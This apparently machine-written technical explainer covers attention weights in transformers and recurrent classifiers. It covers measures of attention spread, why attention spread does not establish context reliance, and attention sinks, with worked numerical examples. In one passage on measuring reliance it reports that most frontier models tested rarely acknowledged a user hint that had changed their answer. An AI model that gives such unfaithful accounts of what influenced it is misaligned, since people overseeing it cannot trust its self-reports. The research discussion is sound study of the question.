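# Attention spread as a measure of context reliance, and whether attention weights explain model behaviour

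## What attention weights are and what it means to rely on context

Attention lets a neural network draw on other items in a sequence while it processes one of them. Language models, which predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it, perform this operation many times for every piece they read or write. Each time, the model computes a number between 0 and 1 for every piece so far, called the attention weight, which sets how much of that piece enters the current calculation. These weights sum to 1. They may be concentrated on a single word or distributed over thousands. Researchers use the term "attention spread" for how widely the weight is distributed across the context, whichever formula they use to measure it.

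Many researchers also treat attention spread as a sign of context reliance, the degree to which a model's output depends on the text it is given. Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention weights support this interpretation. Jain and Wallace (2019) started the dispute in *Attention is not Explanation* with experiments on text classifiers. Wiegreffe and Pinter responded the same year, and work on much larger models has since added evidence.

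### One attention head, in numbers

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token as a vector, a list of numbers. One fixed vector per word is not enough, because words change meaning with their surroundings. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates this with "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", where "it" refers to the chicken. If "tired" is replaced with "wide", "it" refers to the road. Attention supplies this sort of information by mixing the vectors of other tokens into the vector for "it".

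An attention head is a single attention operation with its own learned matrices. For each token, the head multiplies the token's current vector by three of these matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The query represents the token as the one collecting information, the key represents it as a candidate for others to collect from, and the value holds what it passes on if they do. To update position *t*, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every token up to and including *t*, multiplying the entries pairwise and adding the results. The dot product is large when the query and key match. The head then divides each dot product by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in a key, to keep the scores from growing too large. Finally, it applies the softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum.

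$$\alpha_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})} \qquad\qquad z_t = \sum_{i \le t} \alpha_{t,i}\, v_i$$

Here $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the weight that position *t* gives to token *i*, $v_i$ is that token's value vector, and $z_t$ is the output of the head.

Suppose a head is updating the last token of "the river bank". Keys have four entries, so the head divides by 2, and value vectors have just two entries. With made-up numbers:

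| Token | Query · key | Score | Weight | Value vector | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (2, 2) | (0.18, 0.18) |
| river | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (1, 0) | (0.67, 0) |
| bank | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 4) | (0, 0.98) |
| Sum | | | 1.00 | | (0.85, 1.16) |

The weights come from $e^0 = 1$, $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, each divided by their total of 11.11. The pair in the bottom right corner is the head's output. Later parts of the model receive only this pair from the head, not the weights themselves.

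"River" gets two thirds of the weight in this example, but "bank" adds the longer vector because its value vector is four times as long. The last column therefore gives a separate quantity, the token's contribution. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, write it as $\alpha_i v_i$ and rank tokens by its length as well as by weight.

The softmax weights also depend only on the differences between scores. If a context has only three tokens and they match the query equally well, each gets a weight of one third, whether the matches are strong or weak. An even spread can therefore mean that everything in the context is relevant or that nothing is. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) proposes changing the formula because the weights must sum to 1, so a model cannot turn all of them down at once, even when no token deserves much attention.

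### Recurrent classifiers and transformers

The evidence comes from two rather different kinds of model, and findings do not carry over automatically from one to the other.

The classifiers of 2019 were recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running vector, the hidden state, which it recomputes at each step from the new token and the previous hidden state. This vector can in principle carry information from the start of a text, but Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing* that it mostly reflects recent tokens. This is a problem for a sentence like "The flights the airline was canceling were full", where "were" has to agree with the distant "flights" and not the nearer "airline". The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, reduces the problem with a second running vector and a set of gates, which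 are small learned layers. The gates' outputs, mostly close to 0 or 1, erase or keep each entry of the vectors they multiply. A bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) runs two LSTMs, one from each end of the text, and joins their hidden states at every token.

Jain and Wallace mostly studied a BiLSTM with a single attention layer on top. The layer scores each hidden state $h_t$ against a query, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and adds up the hidden states in those proportions:

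$$h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha)$$

The output layer, with parameters $\theta$ and the function $\sigma$, turns the sum into a prediction $\hat{y}$, such as the probability that a film review is positive. The hidden state serves as the value vector. If the task has a second text, such as the question in question answering, the query comes from that text. Otherwise, the query is a fixed learned vector or is absent. The tasks included classifying sentiment, news topics and diagnoses in hospital discharge summaries. Average text length ranged from 8 tokens to more than 2,000 across datasets.

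Such a classifier yields exactly one set of weights per text, which can be shown as a heatmap over the words. But the weights apply to hidden states. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, point out that each state may already contain information from other inputs before attention operates. A weight of 0.4 on the state at "film" may depend a good deal on the word "dreadful" just before it.

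*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer, a translation model that removed recurrence and used only attention to move information between positions. Each attention layer has eight heads that run in parallel. The model joins the heads' outputs, multiplies them by another matrix and adds the result to the token's running vector. A feedforward layer then processes each position separately, and the whole block repeats. Modern language models stack from a dozen to more than a hundred of these blocks. When a model generates text left to right, a mask sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, so their weights are zero.

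Each attention head in a transformer produces its own set of weights at every position. GPT-2 small, released by OpenAI in 2019, has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Mistral-7B, an open model that researchers often study, has 1,024, according to *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026), so it produces about two million sets of weights for a text of 2,048 tokens. Heads in the same model can also attend very differently. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) shows one head in GPT-2 small that attends mainly to the current token, one that spreads its weight almost evenly over everything before it, and one that picks out words in repeated phrases. A transformer therefore has no single heatmap, and any figure for "the model's" attention spread depends on which heads and layers are averaged and how.

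### Context reliance compares two runs

Context reliance, by contrast, does not describe anything inside a model. It is a counterfactual: how much the output changes when some or all of the context goes away or changes. Measuring it takes at least two runs of the model. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a compact version for a single next token *w*, with context *c* and query *q*:

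$$R(w) = \log \frac{P(w \mid c, q)}{P(w \mid q)}$$

Here *P* is the probability that the model gives to the token. The numerator is computed with the context and the denominator without it. If a word has probability 0.8 with the context and 0.2 without it, the result is log 4, about 1.39. If the word has probability 0.8 either way, the result is zero and the model did not rely on the context for that word, however much attention weight it gave the context.

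The same idea works at other scales. *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (2023) compares a translation model's whole distribution over next words with and without the preceding text to find the words that depend on it, such as feminine forms in Italian that follow from an earlier "she". In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to whole answers. They give a model a question with a hint, such as a user's suggestion, then ask the question four more times without the hint. The hint counts as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it and at most once in the four runs without it. If the model gives that answer in at least three of the four runs without the hint, the hint counts as having no influence.

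Zhou and colleagues note that this measures dependence, not internal reliance. A hint that only confirms what the model would have answered anyway scores as non-influential, even if the model processed it thoroughly. The counterfactual definition has the same limit, which can surprise people who expect reliance to mean something like use. In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) deleted examples needed to solve linguistic puzzles. The models rarely declined to answer and often still answered correctly. In those cases, the correct answer did not depend on the deleted examples, even if the models used them when they were present.

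Deleting a token is also different from subtracting its contribution. In the three-token example, subtracting the contribution of "river" would change the head's output from (0.85, 1.16) to (0.18, 1.16). If "river" is deleted instead and the other vectors stay the same, the softmax redistributes its weight, so "the" rises to 0.27, "bank" rises to 0.73, and the output becomes (0.54, 3.46). The second entry triples, even though "river" had contributed nothing to it. In a real model, the deletion would also change the vectors of later tokens in every layer above.

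### From wide attention to heavy reliance

How widely attention spreads, which tokens it falls on, and how much those tokens influence the output are separate questions that are easy to confuse.

Attention spread does not depend on which tokens receive the attention. If the weights of "the" and "river" in the example were swapped, so that "the" held 0.67 and "river" 0.09, attention entropy, the most common measure of spread, would stay the same. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) attaches this caveat to its own entropy figures: low entropy shows concentrated attention, but not that the attended positions are relevant. The tokens that receive the most attention are also not necessarily the most influential, as the contribution column shows. Work on protein models, which treat amino acids much as language models treat words, routinely measures some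 of these properties separately. For every head, *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) reports both the entropy of its attention and how far its attention pattern shifts when the sequence changes. For example, a head that always attends a fixed number of steps back has very concentrated attention, but its pattern hardly shifts.

The inference from wide attention to heavy reliance on context depends on three assumptions that usually go unstated. The first is that a token's weight measures how much the model takes from it. The second is that weight on many tokens means the model takes something from many tokens. The third is that if the model takes a lot from the context, its output would differ without that context. Any of these can be false. Inferring light reliance from narrow attention is no safer. A head that copies the next digit of a phone number from earlier in the text may put all its weight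 on one token, with an entropy of zero, and the answer would be lost without that digit.

Still, people often infer reliance from attention weights, with varying degrees of caution. In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) sort the tokens of a model's reasoning by attention entropy. They describe low-entropy tokens as relying on concentrated support and high-entropy tokens as gathering diffuse context. They hedge this interpretation by calling entropy a diagnostic of support, not an estimate of importance, and saying that they test its causal relevance only indirectly. Other work infers reliance from where attention lands. *COMPASS* (2025) calls the share of a head's attention that lands on the prompt the "Context Reliance Score". *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) finds that models fine-tuned with relevant documents put more attention on context tokens, and concludes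 that they rely on the context more heavily. Both may well be right about their models, but attention mass alone does not establish it. The same attention measurement can even be interpreted in opposite ways. *When Context Misleads* (2026), a study of how models process misleading sentences, warns that diffuse attention need not mean confusion, since the model may need to gather information from many places.

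Attention weights look like importance scores because they are positive, sum to 1 and come one per token, and the model already computes them. Measuring importance by deleting words takes more computation. Testing every token of a text of *n* tokens takes *n* + 1 runs, and testing every generated word against every word before it takes a number of runs that grows with the square of the length. Asking the model what influenced it takes little computation but is unreliable. When a user's suggestion had changed the answer, nine of the eleven frontier models that Zhou and colleagues tested acknowledged it in only 1 to 31% of cases. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) looks for a similar gap at the level of single words, where removing a word changes the text but the model judges that it would not. The convenience of attention weights is a weak argument for using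 them, though, because gradients are also easy to compute. Bastings and Filippova observe that a gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each input word, takes one line of code and one backward pass through the network.

Vaswani and colleagues suggested in 2017 that attention might make models more interpretable, and showed examples in which heads seemed to follow the grammar of a sentence. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what actually produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. For example, an attention heatmap that highlights "dreadful" in a hostile film review is plausible, but it would look just as plausible if the classifier had based its output on the length of the review.

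## How attention weights are turned into measures of spread and reach

A heatmap is enough to show how one classifier attends to one film review. For a transformer with a thousand heads, researchers usually reduce each set of weights to a single number and then average the numbers. Several formulas exist for the first step, and they can rank two heads in opposite orders from the same weights. Researchers must also choose how to do the averaging.

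### Seven measures and one example

Most measures of spread start from attention entropy. For a head that gives the weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_N$ to the *N* tokens it can attend to, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i \ln \alpha_i$$

Entropy is 0 when one token holds all the weight and reaches its maximum, $\ln N$, when all *N* tokens have equal weight. Some researchers use base-2 logarithms instead of natural ones, which makes every value about 1.44 times larger, so entropies from different papers are not always directly comparable.

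Suppose a head attends to eight consecutive tokens, starting with the current token and going back, with weights 0.6, 0.12, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.02.

| Measure | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | $H$ | 1.38 |
| Normalised entropy | $H / \ln N$ | 0.66 |
| Exponential of entropy | $e^{H}$ | 4.0 tokens |
| Participation ratio | $1 / \sum_i \alpha_i^2$ | 2.6 tokens |
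| 90% count | Fewest tokens whose weights add up to at least 0.9 | 5 tokens |
| Mean attention distance | $\sum_i \alpha_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is how many positions back token *i* lies | 1.1 positions |
| Share on a segment *S* | $\sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i$ | 0.22 for the second and third tokens |

The table gives three values for the number of tokens this head attends to: 5, 4.0 and 2.6. They differ because the formulas treat small weights differently. The 90% count adds the weights from the largest down (0.6, 0.72, 0.82, 0.87, 0.92) and stops at the fifth token, where the total passes 90%. Every token included counts equally, whether its weight is 0.6 or 0.05. The 90% threshold is arbitrary, and a threshold of 50% would give one token, 70% two, and 95% six.

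The exponential of entropy is the number of equally weighted tokens that would have the same entropy. *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (2026), which applies the formula to image patches instead of tokens, warns that a value of 4 does not mean that four patches share the weight equally. In the example, one token has 0.6 of the weight and seven others share the rest.

Squaring shrinks small weights much more than large ones, so the participation ratio depends mostly on the largest weights. In the example, the squared weights add up to 0.39, of which the top token contributes 0.36. The participation ratio never exceeds the exponential of entropy, but the 90% count can be higher or lower than both. With ten equal weights, the 90% count is 9, while the other two measures are 10. Softmax weights have no natural boundary between attended and ignored tokens, so a claim like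 "this head attends to five tokens" is hard to interpret unless the counting rule is also given.

Like entropy, the next four measures do not depend on which token holds which weight, but mean attention distance does. If the eight weights were reversed, with 0.6 on the token seven positions back, the distance would rise from 1.1 to 5.9.

The share of attention on a segment depends on which tokens receive the weight. Vig and Belinkov computed it for parts of speech in GPT-2 small and found one head in a late layer that puts 43% of its attention on nouns, against an average of 21% over all heads. The "Context Reliance Score" in COMPASS is also a share of this kind. A share is hard to interpret without a baseline, because a head that spreads its weight evenly over a 1,000-token context gives a 900-token document a share of 0.9 without favouring it.

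Researchers often drop some tokens before applying a formula and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1, which can change the result a lot. Without the token that holds 0.6, the exponential of entropy in the example rises from 4.0 to 5.8, even though only seven tokens remain. Vig and Belinkov drop the first token of each sentence because it is often an attention sink, a position that receives much weight but carries little information. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that the average entropy in the language model LLaMA-8B is 1.21 with the first token and 2.61 without it, equivalent to about 3 and 14 tokens.

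### Longer contexts inflate the numbers

Entropy tends to grow with the length of the context, even if the head's preference for tokens that match the query stays the same. Suppose that one token matches the query and scores 5 points above all the others, which score the same. In a context of 100 tokens, the softmax gives the matching token a weight of 0.60. In a context of 1,000 tokens, the same 5-point lead gives it only 0.13, because the other 999 tokens each get a little weight. The exponential of entropy rises from about 12 tokens to about 600.

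*Relevant and Irrelevant* (2026), which applies methods from statistical physics to attention, encountered this problem when comparing contexts of 16, 32, 64 and 128 tokens. The participation ratio grew roughly in proportion to context length in both training regimes it examined. The paper concludes that this growth is an artefact of the softmax and that any statistic of spread will tend to show it, even for a model that has learned to concentrate on a fixed number of positions. It instead uses a measure computed from the whole matrix of attention weights, which does not describe the spread at any one position.

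The usual remedy is to divide the entropy by $\ln N$, so that the maximum is always 1, but this creates a distortion in the other direction. A head that always spreads its weight evenly over ten tokens would appear to become more selective as the text grows, because its normalised entropy is 0.50 in a context of 100 tokens and 0.33 in a context of 1,000.

Normalised entropy also gives very different attention patterns similar scores near 1. A head that puts no weight on half of 1,000 patches and spreads its weight evenly over the rest scores 0.90. *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* found values close to 1 for most models it compared and describes them as hard to interpret. It reports $e^H / N$ instead, which would be 0.5 for the head in this example. Even on this scale, the attention from words for medical entities to the image covered nearly all of the patches, so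 there was little sign that the heads focused on a particular region.

### Averaging over heads and layers

If one head in a layer puts all its weight on "river" and another puts all its weight on "bank", each has an entropy of 0, so their average entropy is 0. Averaging their weights before computing entropy instead gives 0.5 on each word, with an entropy of 0.69, whose exponential is 2.

The entropy of attention weights averaged across heads is never lower than the average of the heads' separate entropies, and the gap measures how much the heads differ in where they attend. With *K* heads, the gap can be as large as $\ln K$. In a layer of 32 heads, these differences alone can therefore multiply the apparent number of attended tokens by up to 32.

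Li and colleagues average the attention weights over all heads of a layer and then compute the entropy, while *Integral Transformer* (2025), which proposes a less noisy form of attention, computes the entropy of each head and then averages over the layer. Under Li and colleagues' method, the same high value could come from heads that each attend broadly or from heads that each look up a single, different token, which is closer to several precise retrievals than to diffuse attention.

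Averaging can also hide heads that hardly vary. In *From Rigid to Dynamic*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the entropy of each head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In some heads the entropy stayed below 0.00001 throughout a text, while in others it fluctuated widely from one stretch of the text to the next. The same head could be steady on one text and fluctuate on another, so a figure measured on one set of texts may not describe the head on others. To save computation, Xu and colleagues estimate these entropies from a compressed attention matrix that works with blocks of text, so a near-zero value shows that a head puts nearly all its weight on one block, but not necessarily on one token.

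The type of average also matters, because different averages can give quite different descriptions of the same model. Suppose that nine heads each attend to 10 tokens and a tenth attends to 1,000. The arithmetic mean is 109, which is far from the count for any head. The geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten values' product, is about 16. Researchers who average entropies and then take the exponential get the geometric mean of the token counts, often without mentioning it. Averaging the counts directly gives the arithmetic mean.

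### Attention spread in four language models

Pankov and Harik (2025), in *SUS backprop*, measured every head of four models with the 90% count, which they call "attention spread". They did so because they wanted to make training do less work. Training works backwards through every attention weight to find how it affected the error, and skipping most of this work would be reasonable if most weights were tiny.

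The measurements come from three OPT models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, and Mistral-7B, and are averaged over 1,000 sequences from The Pile, a large public collection of text. The sequences were up to 2,048 tokens long for the OPT models and up to 1,570 for Mistral, the most that fitted on the available hardware.

Dividing the 90% count by the number of available tokens gives the fraction of the context that a head needs to reach 90% of its weight. Pankov and Harik add up the counts for all positions so far and divide by the sum of the position numbers, instead of averaging the fractions over positions. If a head's count is 5 at position 10 and 50 at position 1,000, the average of the fractions is 0.28, but the ratio of the sums is 0.05. Their method reduces noise and gives most of the influence to late positions, where the context is long.

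In all four models, the fraction was largest in the lowest layers, fell quickly to around 0.1, stayed there through most layers, and rose slightly near the top. These values are arithmetic means over the heads in a layer, for texts of about 2,000 tokens. Within a layer, most heads had a limited spread that grew more slowly than the text length, but a few had a much wider spread that grew almost in proportion to it.

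Those few heads pull the arithmetic mean up, while the many narrow heads keep the geometric mean noticeably lower. The ratio between the two means kept growing as the texts got longer. Saying that models spread their attention over about a tenth of their context is therefore true of the arithmetic mean but misleading about the typical head. Some heads fit neither group, especially in the OPT models, where their spread levelled off, shrank after an initial rise, or rose and fell at regular intervals. Pankov and Harik found no obvious pattern in where these heads occur.

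Mistral, the largest of the four, had the lowest spread overall. Pankov and Harik find this encouraging for their method, but Mistral differs from the OPT models in architecture and training as well as size, so the comparison cannot show that larger models attend more narrowly.

The count measures how many tokens hold the weight, which is not quite how many contribute to the head's output. Pankov and Harik connect the two only on average, and only by assuming that the value vectors are statistically independent. Their main experiment gives a reason to doubt that wide heads use everything they attend to. They randomly cut about 99% of the connections in the smallest OPT model's backward computation, keeping at most 25 to 30 per token and head on average, and scaled up those that remained to compensate. This increased the variance of the gradient, the signal that the model learns from, by only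 about 1% on texts of about 2,000 tokens.

Cutting attention weights caused little trouble in wide heads, which should have suffered most because they have hundreds of similar weights and no obvious ones to keep. Pankov and Harik speculate that the tokens these heads attend to carry largely the same information, or that the heads do not extract much of value. Either would mean that wide attention does not imply heavy reliance on the context. The evidence is indirect because it concerns learning signals in one small model, and the forward computation that produces the model's output kept all its weights.

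### Wide attention is not the same as distant attention

Wide attention and long reach often go together. If a head spreads its weight evenly over all the preceding text, its mean distance is about half the length of that text. On 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia, Vig and Belinkov found a correlation of 0.61 between the entropy and the mean distance of GPT-2 small's heads, where 1 means a perfect linear relation.

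The head with the longest reach was an exception. Its mean distance was 14.2 tokens, in sentences that averaged about 28 tokens, but its entropy was only 0.41, one of the lowest in the model and equivalent to spreading attention evenly over about 1.5 tokens. This head picks out words in repeated phrases, which often occur far apart. Searching for high entropy would therefore miss a head that uses distant context.

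Li and colleagues show that the relation between entropy and distance can reverse depending on how entropy is calculated. They ranked the tokens in solutions written by Qwen3 models by attention entropy and compared the bottom 20% with the top 20%. With normalised entropy, the low-entropy tokens attended slightly farther back than the high-entropy ones, but with raw entropy, the high-entropy tokens attended much farther back. Raw entropy can reach higher values late in a text, where more tokens are visible, so the ranking partly sorts tokens by position. The difference shrank when Li and colleagues restricted the raw measure to the first 512 tokens of each solution, and it was weak when they computed entropy from only the 256 largest weights.

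Under all of these definitions, low-entropy tokens needed fewer positions to accumulate 50%, 70% or 90% of their weight. Li and colleagues conclude that entropy measures how concentrated attention is and should not be used to measure distance. The instability of distance is more informative than the agreement on concentration, since entropy and these counts summarize the same weights.

They also checked whether attention entropy merely reflects the model's uncertainty about the next token. Across 97,995 tokens, the correlation between the two was weak and negative (−0.19). Words like "Maybe" and "Wait" tended to be hard to predict but had concentrated attention, while words like "divide" and "minus" could be easy to predict and still have diffuse attention.

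Li and colleagues then tested whether the two groups of tokens matter differently in training. In their reinforcement learning set-up, a model writes solutions to maths problems and learns from whether the final answers are correct. They restricted this learning to a fifth of the tokens in each solution and measured accuracy on four maths benchmarks:

| Tokens used for learning in Qwen3-8B-Base | Average accuracy |
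|---|---|
| All | 34.4% |
| A random 20% | 33.7% |
| The 20% with the lowest attention entropy | 31.7% |
| The 20% with the highest attention entropy | 22.1% |

Training on high-entropy tokens alone was unstable, and five of eight runs collapsed, for example into very short answers. The other three scored 12.3% on AIME, a difficult competition, compared with 5.8% for training on all tokens. Li and colleagues treat this as a hint rather than a result about the method, because they could identify the successful runs only afterwards.

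When Li and colleagues kept all the tokens but moved the emphasis from low-entropy to high-entropy tokens during training, average accuracy rose to between 37.2% and 37.4%, whether they took the entropy from a shallow, middle or deep layer. Reversing the order, with middle-layer entropy, still gave 36.9%, so most of the gain in average accuracy did not depend on the order. Attention entropy evidently separates tokens that behave differently in training. The experiments do not show that high-entropy tokens rely on more of their context, because Li and colleagues never removed context to see what changed. They describe the work as a case study of Qwen models and say it does not locate causes in particular heads.

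### Reading, retrieval and proteins

Psycholinguists have used attention entropy to model how people read. In one influential theory, readers have to retrieve earlier words from memory when they reach a new one, and similar candidates interfere with each other. Attention spread over many candidates seems analogous to this interference. The entropy of GPT-2's attention helps predict how long people spend on each word of a story, even after accounting for how unexpected the word was. The effect has been less consistent in eye-tracking data.

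*When Context Misleads* applied the idea to short Dutch stories that contain a contradiction. In one, Megan eats a yellow pear but does not eat a green apple, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. People often miss the contradiction because an apple has already been mentioned. In a control version, the earlier sentences mention only pears. For each head, the researchers computed the entropy of the attention weights at the word "again", after dropping the weight that the word gives itself and rescaling the rest. In a medium-sized Dutch GPT-2 model, most of the heads whose entropy differed between the two versions were in the later half of the layers. Some heads had higher entropy in the contradictory version, and others had lower entropy.

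They then set the value vectors of the 25 heads with the largest differences to zero. This changed how surprising the model found the final "apple" in every version that had mentioned an apple before, but not in the version that had not. Entropy helped find heads that matter to this task, but they chose the heads by how much entropy changed between two texts, not by how high it was.

*Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* illustrates how much average entropy can explain about a model's performance. The study compared models with 0.6 billion parameters that had the same overall attention capacity but divided it into many narrow heads or a few wide ones, where width means the length of a head's vectors. The researchers measured entropy as the models were about to produce each of the first three tokens of an answer, in contexts of about 32,000 and 64,000 tokens.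 Training on long texts reduced entropy in every model. Models with 128-entry heads kept the highest entropy and retrieved information worst, scoring 31 out of 100 on a standard retrieval benchmark.

The researchers conclude that sharper attention may help retrieval but does not by itself explain the advantage of wider heads. The results so far fit the idea that sharper attention means better retrieval, but models with 256-entry and 512-entry heads had similar entropies and scored 35 and 41. That gap of about 6 points is uncertain, because scores varied by roughly 4 to 6 points between repeated training runs.

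*Induction Meets Biology* shows why entropy needs to be paired with another measure. The paper studies protein models, which learn to fill in a missing amino acid from the rest of the sequence. If a stretch of the protein occurs twice, the model can look up the missing amino acid in the other copy. The paper identifies 149 heads, out of 1,152 in the model ESM-3, that consistently matter for this task. Of these, 99 attend to positions a fixed number of steps away, 43 favour particular amino acids, and a handful are induction heads, which attend to the matching position in the other copy.

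Fixed-distance heads and induction heads both tend to have low entropy. One type attends to the same relative position whatever amino acid is there, and the other finds the item that gives the answer, so entropy alone would group together heads with very different uses of the context. The researchers' measure of how far a pattern shifts, which they call context sensitivity, compares a head's attention patterns *A* on the original protein and *A′* on an altered version. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

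$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{q} \sum_{k} A_{q,k} \ln \frac{A_{q,k}}{A'_{q,k}}$$

Here *q* runs over the *n* positions that attend and *k* over the positions they attend to. The score is zero if the pattern does not change. Suppose a head gives two tokens weights of 0.9 and 0.1 in the original and 0.1 and 0.9 in the altered version. The entropy is 0.33 in both cases, but the divergence at that position is 1.76.

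Context sensitivity is a property of the attention weights and does not measure context reliance. A head can redirect all its attention to a different token and still output almost the same vector if the two tokens have similar value vectors.

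## Attention sinks and how they distort measures of spread

In trained transformers, much of the attention weight goes to attention sinks. In language models, the sink is usually the first token, which is often a marker placed at the start of every text. Sinks complicate any measure of spread because a head can concentrate its weight heavily on a sink and still take almost no information from it.

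### Where the weight goes

*Contribution Weights* reports that the first token in Llama-3.1-8B receives 70.8% of the attention, averaged over all heads, layers and positions in a sample of educational web pages, but accounts for only 14.2% of what the attention layers output. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, measured 46.7% on the first token in a model trained at Alibaba, and 83% in one of its layers. Very small models also develop sinks. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, trained models with about one million parameters on 96-token sequences. Their standard version put 31.6% of its attention on the first token, where an even split would give it 1%.

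*What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that the first token becomes a sink even in models without a start marker. It also reports that this sink is absent in layers where each token can see only a fixed window of recent tokens. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, lists other tokens that can become sinks, including punctuation and words with little meaning in language models, and patches of plain background in image models. In BERT, an older language model, the middle layers favour a marker that separates sentences, and the deep layers favour full stops.

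### Why sinks form

The most common explanation is that a sink lets a head do nothing. A head's attention weights must sum to 1 even when it has nothing useful to add. If it puts nearly all of its weight on a token with a tiny value vector, its output is close to zero.

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, show that a head which stays silent in this way must have a sink with a small value vector. Suppose the sink holds at least $1 - \varepsilon$ of the weight and the head's output has a length of at most $\delta$. The other tokens hold at most $\varepsilon$ of the weight between them, so they can cancel only a little of the sink's contribution. If $V_{\max}$ is the length of the longest value vector, the sink's own value vector $v_s$ must satisfy

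$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V_{\max}}{1 - \varepsilon}$$

If the sink gets 90% of the weight, the output is no longer than 0.05 and the longest value vector has length 1, then the sink's value vector can be no longer than 0.17. The value vectors of real sinks are about this short. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, compared the length of the first token's value vector with that of a typical one from the same head in five models. The median ratio was between 0.05 and 0.30.

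Two training experiments support this explanation. Qiu and colleagues added a gate, like those in an LSTM, to each head's output, so that a head could suppress its output without a sink. The first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. Rizwan and colleagues changed the training task. When their small model had to predict every token in a sequence, the first token's share averaged 31.6%, although it varied widely across the three training runs (45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5%). When the model had to produce only the final answer, the share was 4.9%, and accuracy on that answer hardly changed. This result fits the idea that sinks come from positions where a head must produce an output but has little to read.

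Another explanation is that sinks protect against too much mixing between tokens. After many layers of attention, the tokens' vectors can become too similar to tell apart, and weight on a sink slows this down. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites earlier work in which removing the start marker from a trained model substantially harmed performance, especially on long texts. But the same harm would occur if heads needed the sink in order to do nothing, so this result does not support one explanation over the other.

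*Contribution Weights* reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, the value vectors of ordinary tokens tend to point in a similar direction, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite). The sink's value vector points slightly away from them, at about −0.2. A head that gives small weights to hundreds of tokens would therefore build up a component in their shared direction, which the sink's vector partly cancels.

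For example, suppose that ordinary value vectors have length 1, the sink's has length 0.2, and the cosines are as above. If a head puts all its weight on the sink, its output has length 0.20. The output is shortest, about 0.14, when the head puts 75% of its weight on the sink and spreads the rest evenly over many ordinary tokens. So even the weight outside the sink need not mean that the head is taking much from the context.

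To test whether the sink's value matters, the researchers shrank it towards zero in layers 2 to 30 without directly changing the attention weights in those layers. The model's predictions became steadily worse as the value shrank, which suggests that the sink does more than absorb unwanted attention.

A third explanation addresses why the first token in particular becomes the sink. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, start from the fact that the first token can attend only to itself. Every later token receives an average of several value vectors, which varies less than the individual vectors do. The first token's vector therefore varies more across its entries and across texts. In Llama-2-7B, a feedforward layer amplifies this difference into a few extremely large entries, which produce high attention scores in the next layer.

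They tested this by creating a sink at position 10. The token there became a sink when they stopped it from attending to earlier tokens. It also became one when they left its attention unchanged and amplified its vector's deviation from the average. Lengthening the vector by the same factor did not create a sink. These interventions are good evidence for why the first position is special, but they do not explain why heads benefit from having a sink, so the three explanations are compatible.

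### When a sink is inert and when it carries information

Attention weights alone cannot show whether a sink silences a head or passes information to every other token. Fesser and colleagues trained small models on two tasks, one for each kind of sink. In the first, a head had to output nothing for some tokens and copy the rest, and it learned a sink with a value vector close to zero. In the second, a model had to add a transformed version of one chosen token to all the others. It also learned to put most of its attention on a single token, but that token's value vector was as long as any other.

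They then looked for both types in trained image models, such as DINOv2, and changed the sinks to see how much the model's final representation of the image changed:

| Change | Sink with a near-zero value | Sink with a full-sized value |
|---|---|---|
| Set its value to zero | Little effect | Large effect |
| Use the sink value from another image | Little effect | Fairly small effect |
| Use an ordinary token's value | Large effect | Large effect |
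| Remove attention to the sink | Large effect | Large effect |

The first three changes keep the attention pattern and alter only the sink's contribution to the head's output. They show that the exact value of a near-zero sink does not matter as long as it is small. But removing attention to the sink is disruptive, because the softmax then moves the weight to other tokens and the head's output is no longer near zero.

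The sinks with full-sized values do contribute something, but replacing a sink's value with one from another image works nearly as well. Their contribution is therefore largely the same for every image. Such a sink can have a large effect on the output without making the model rely more on the particular input.

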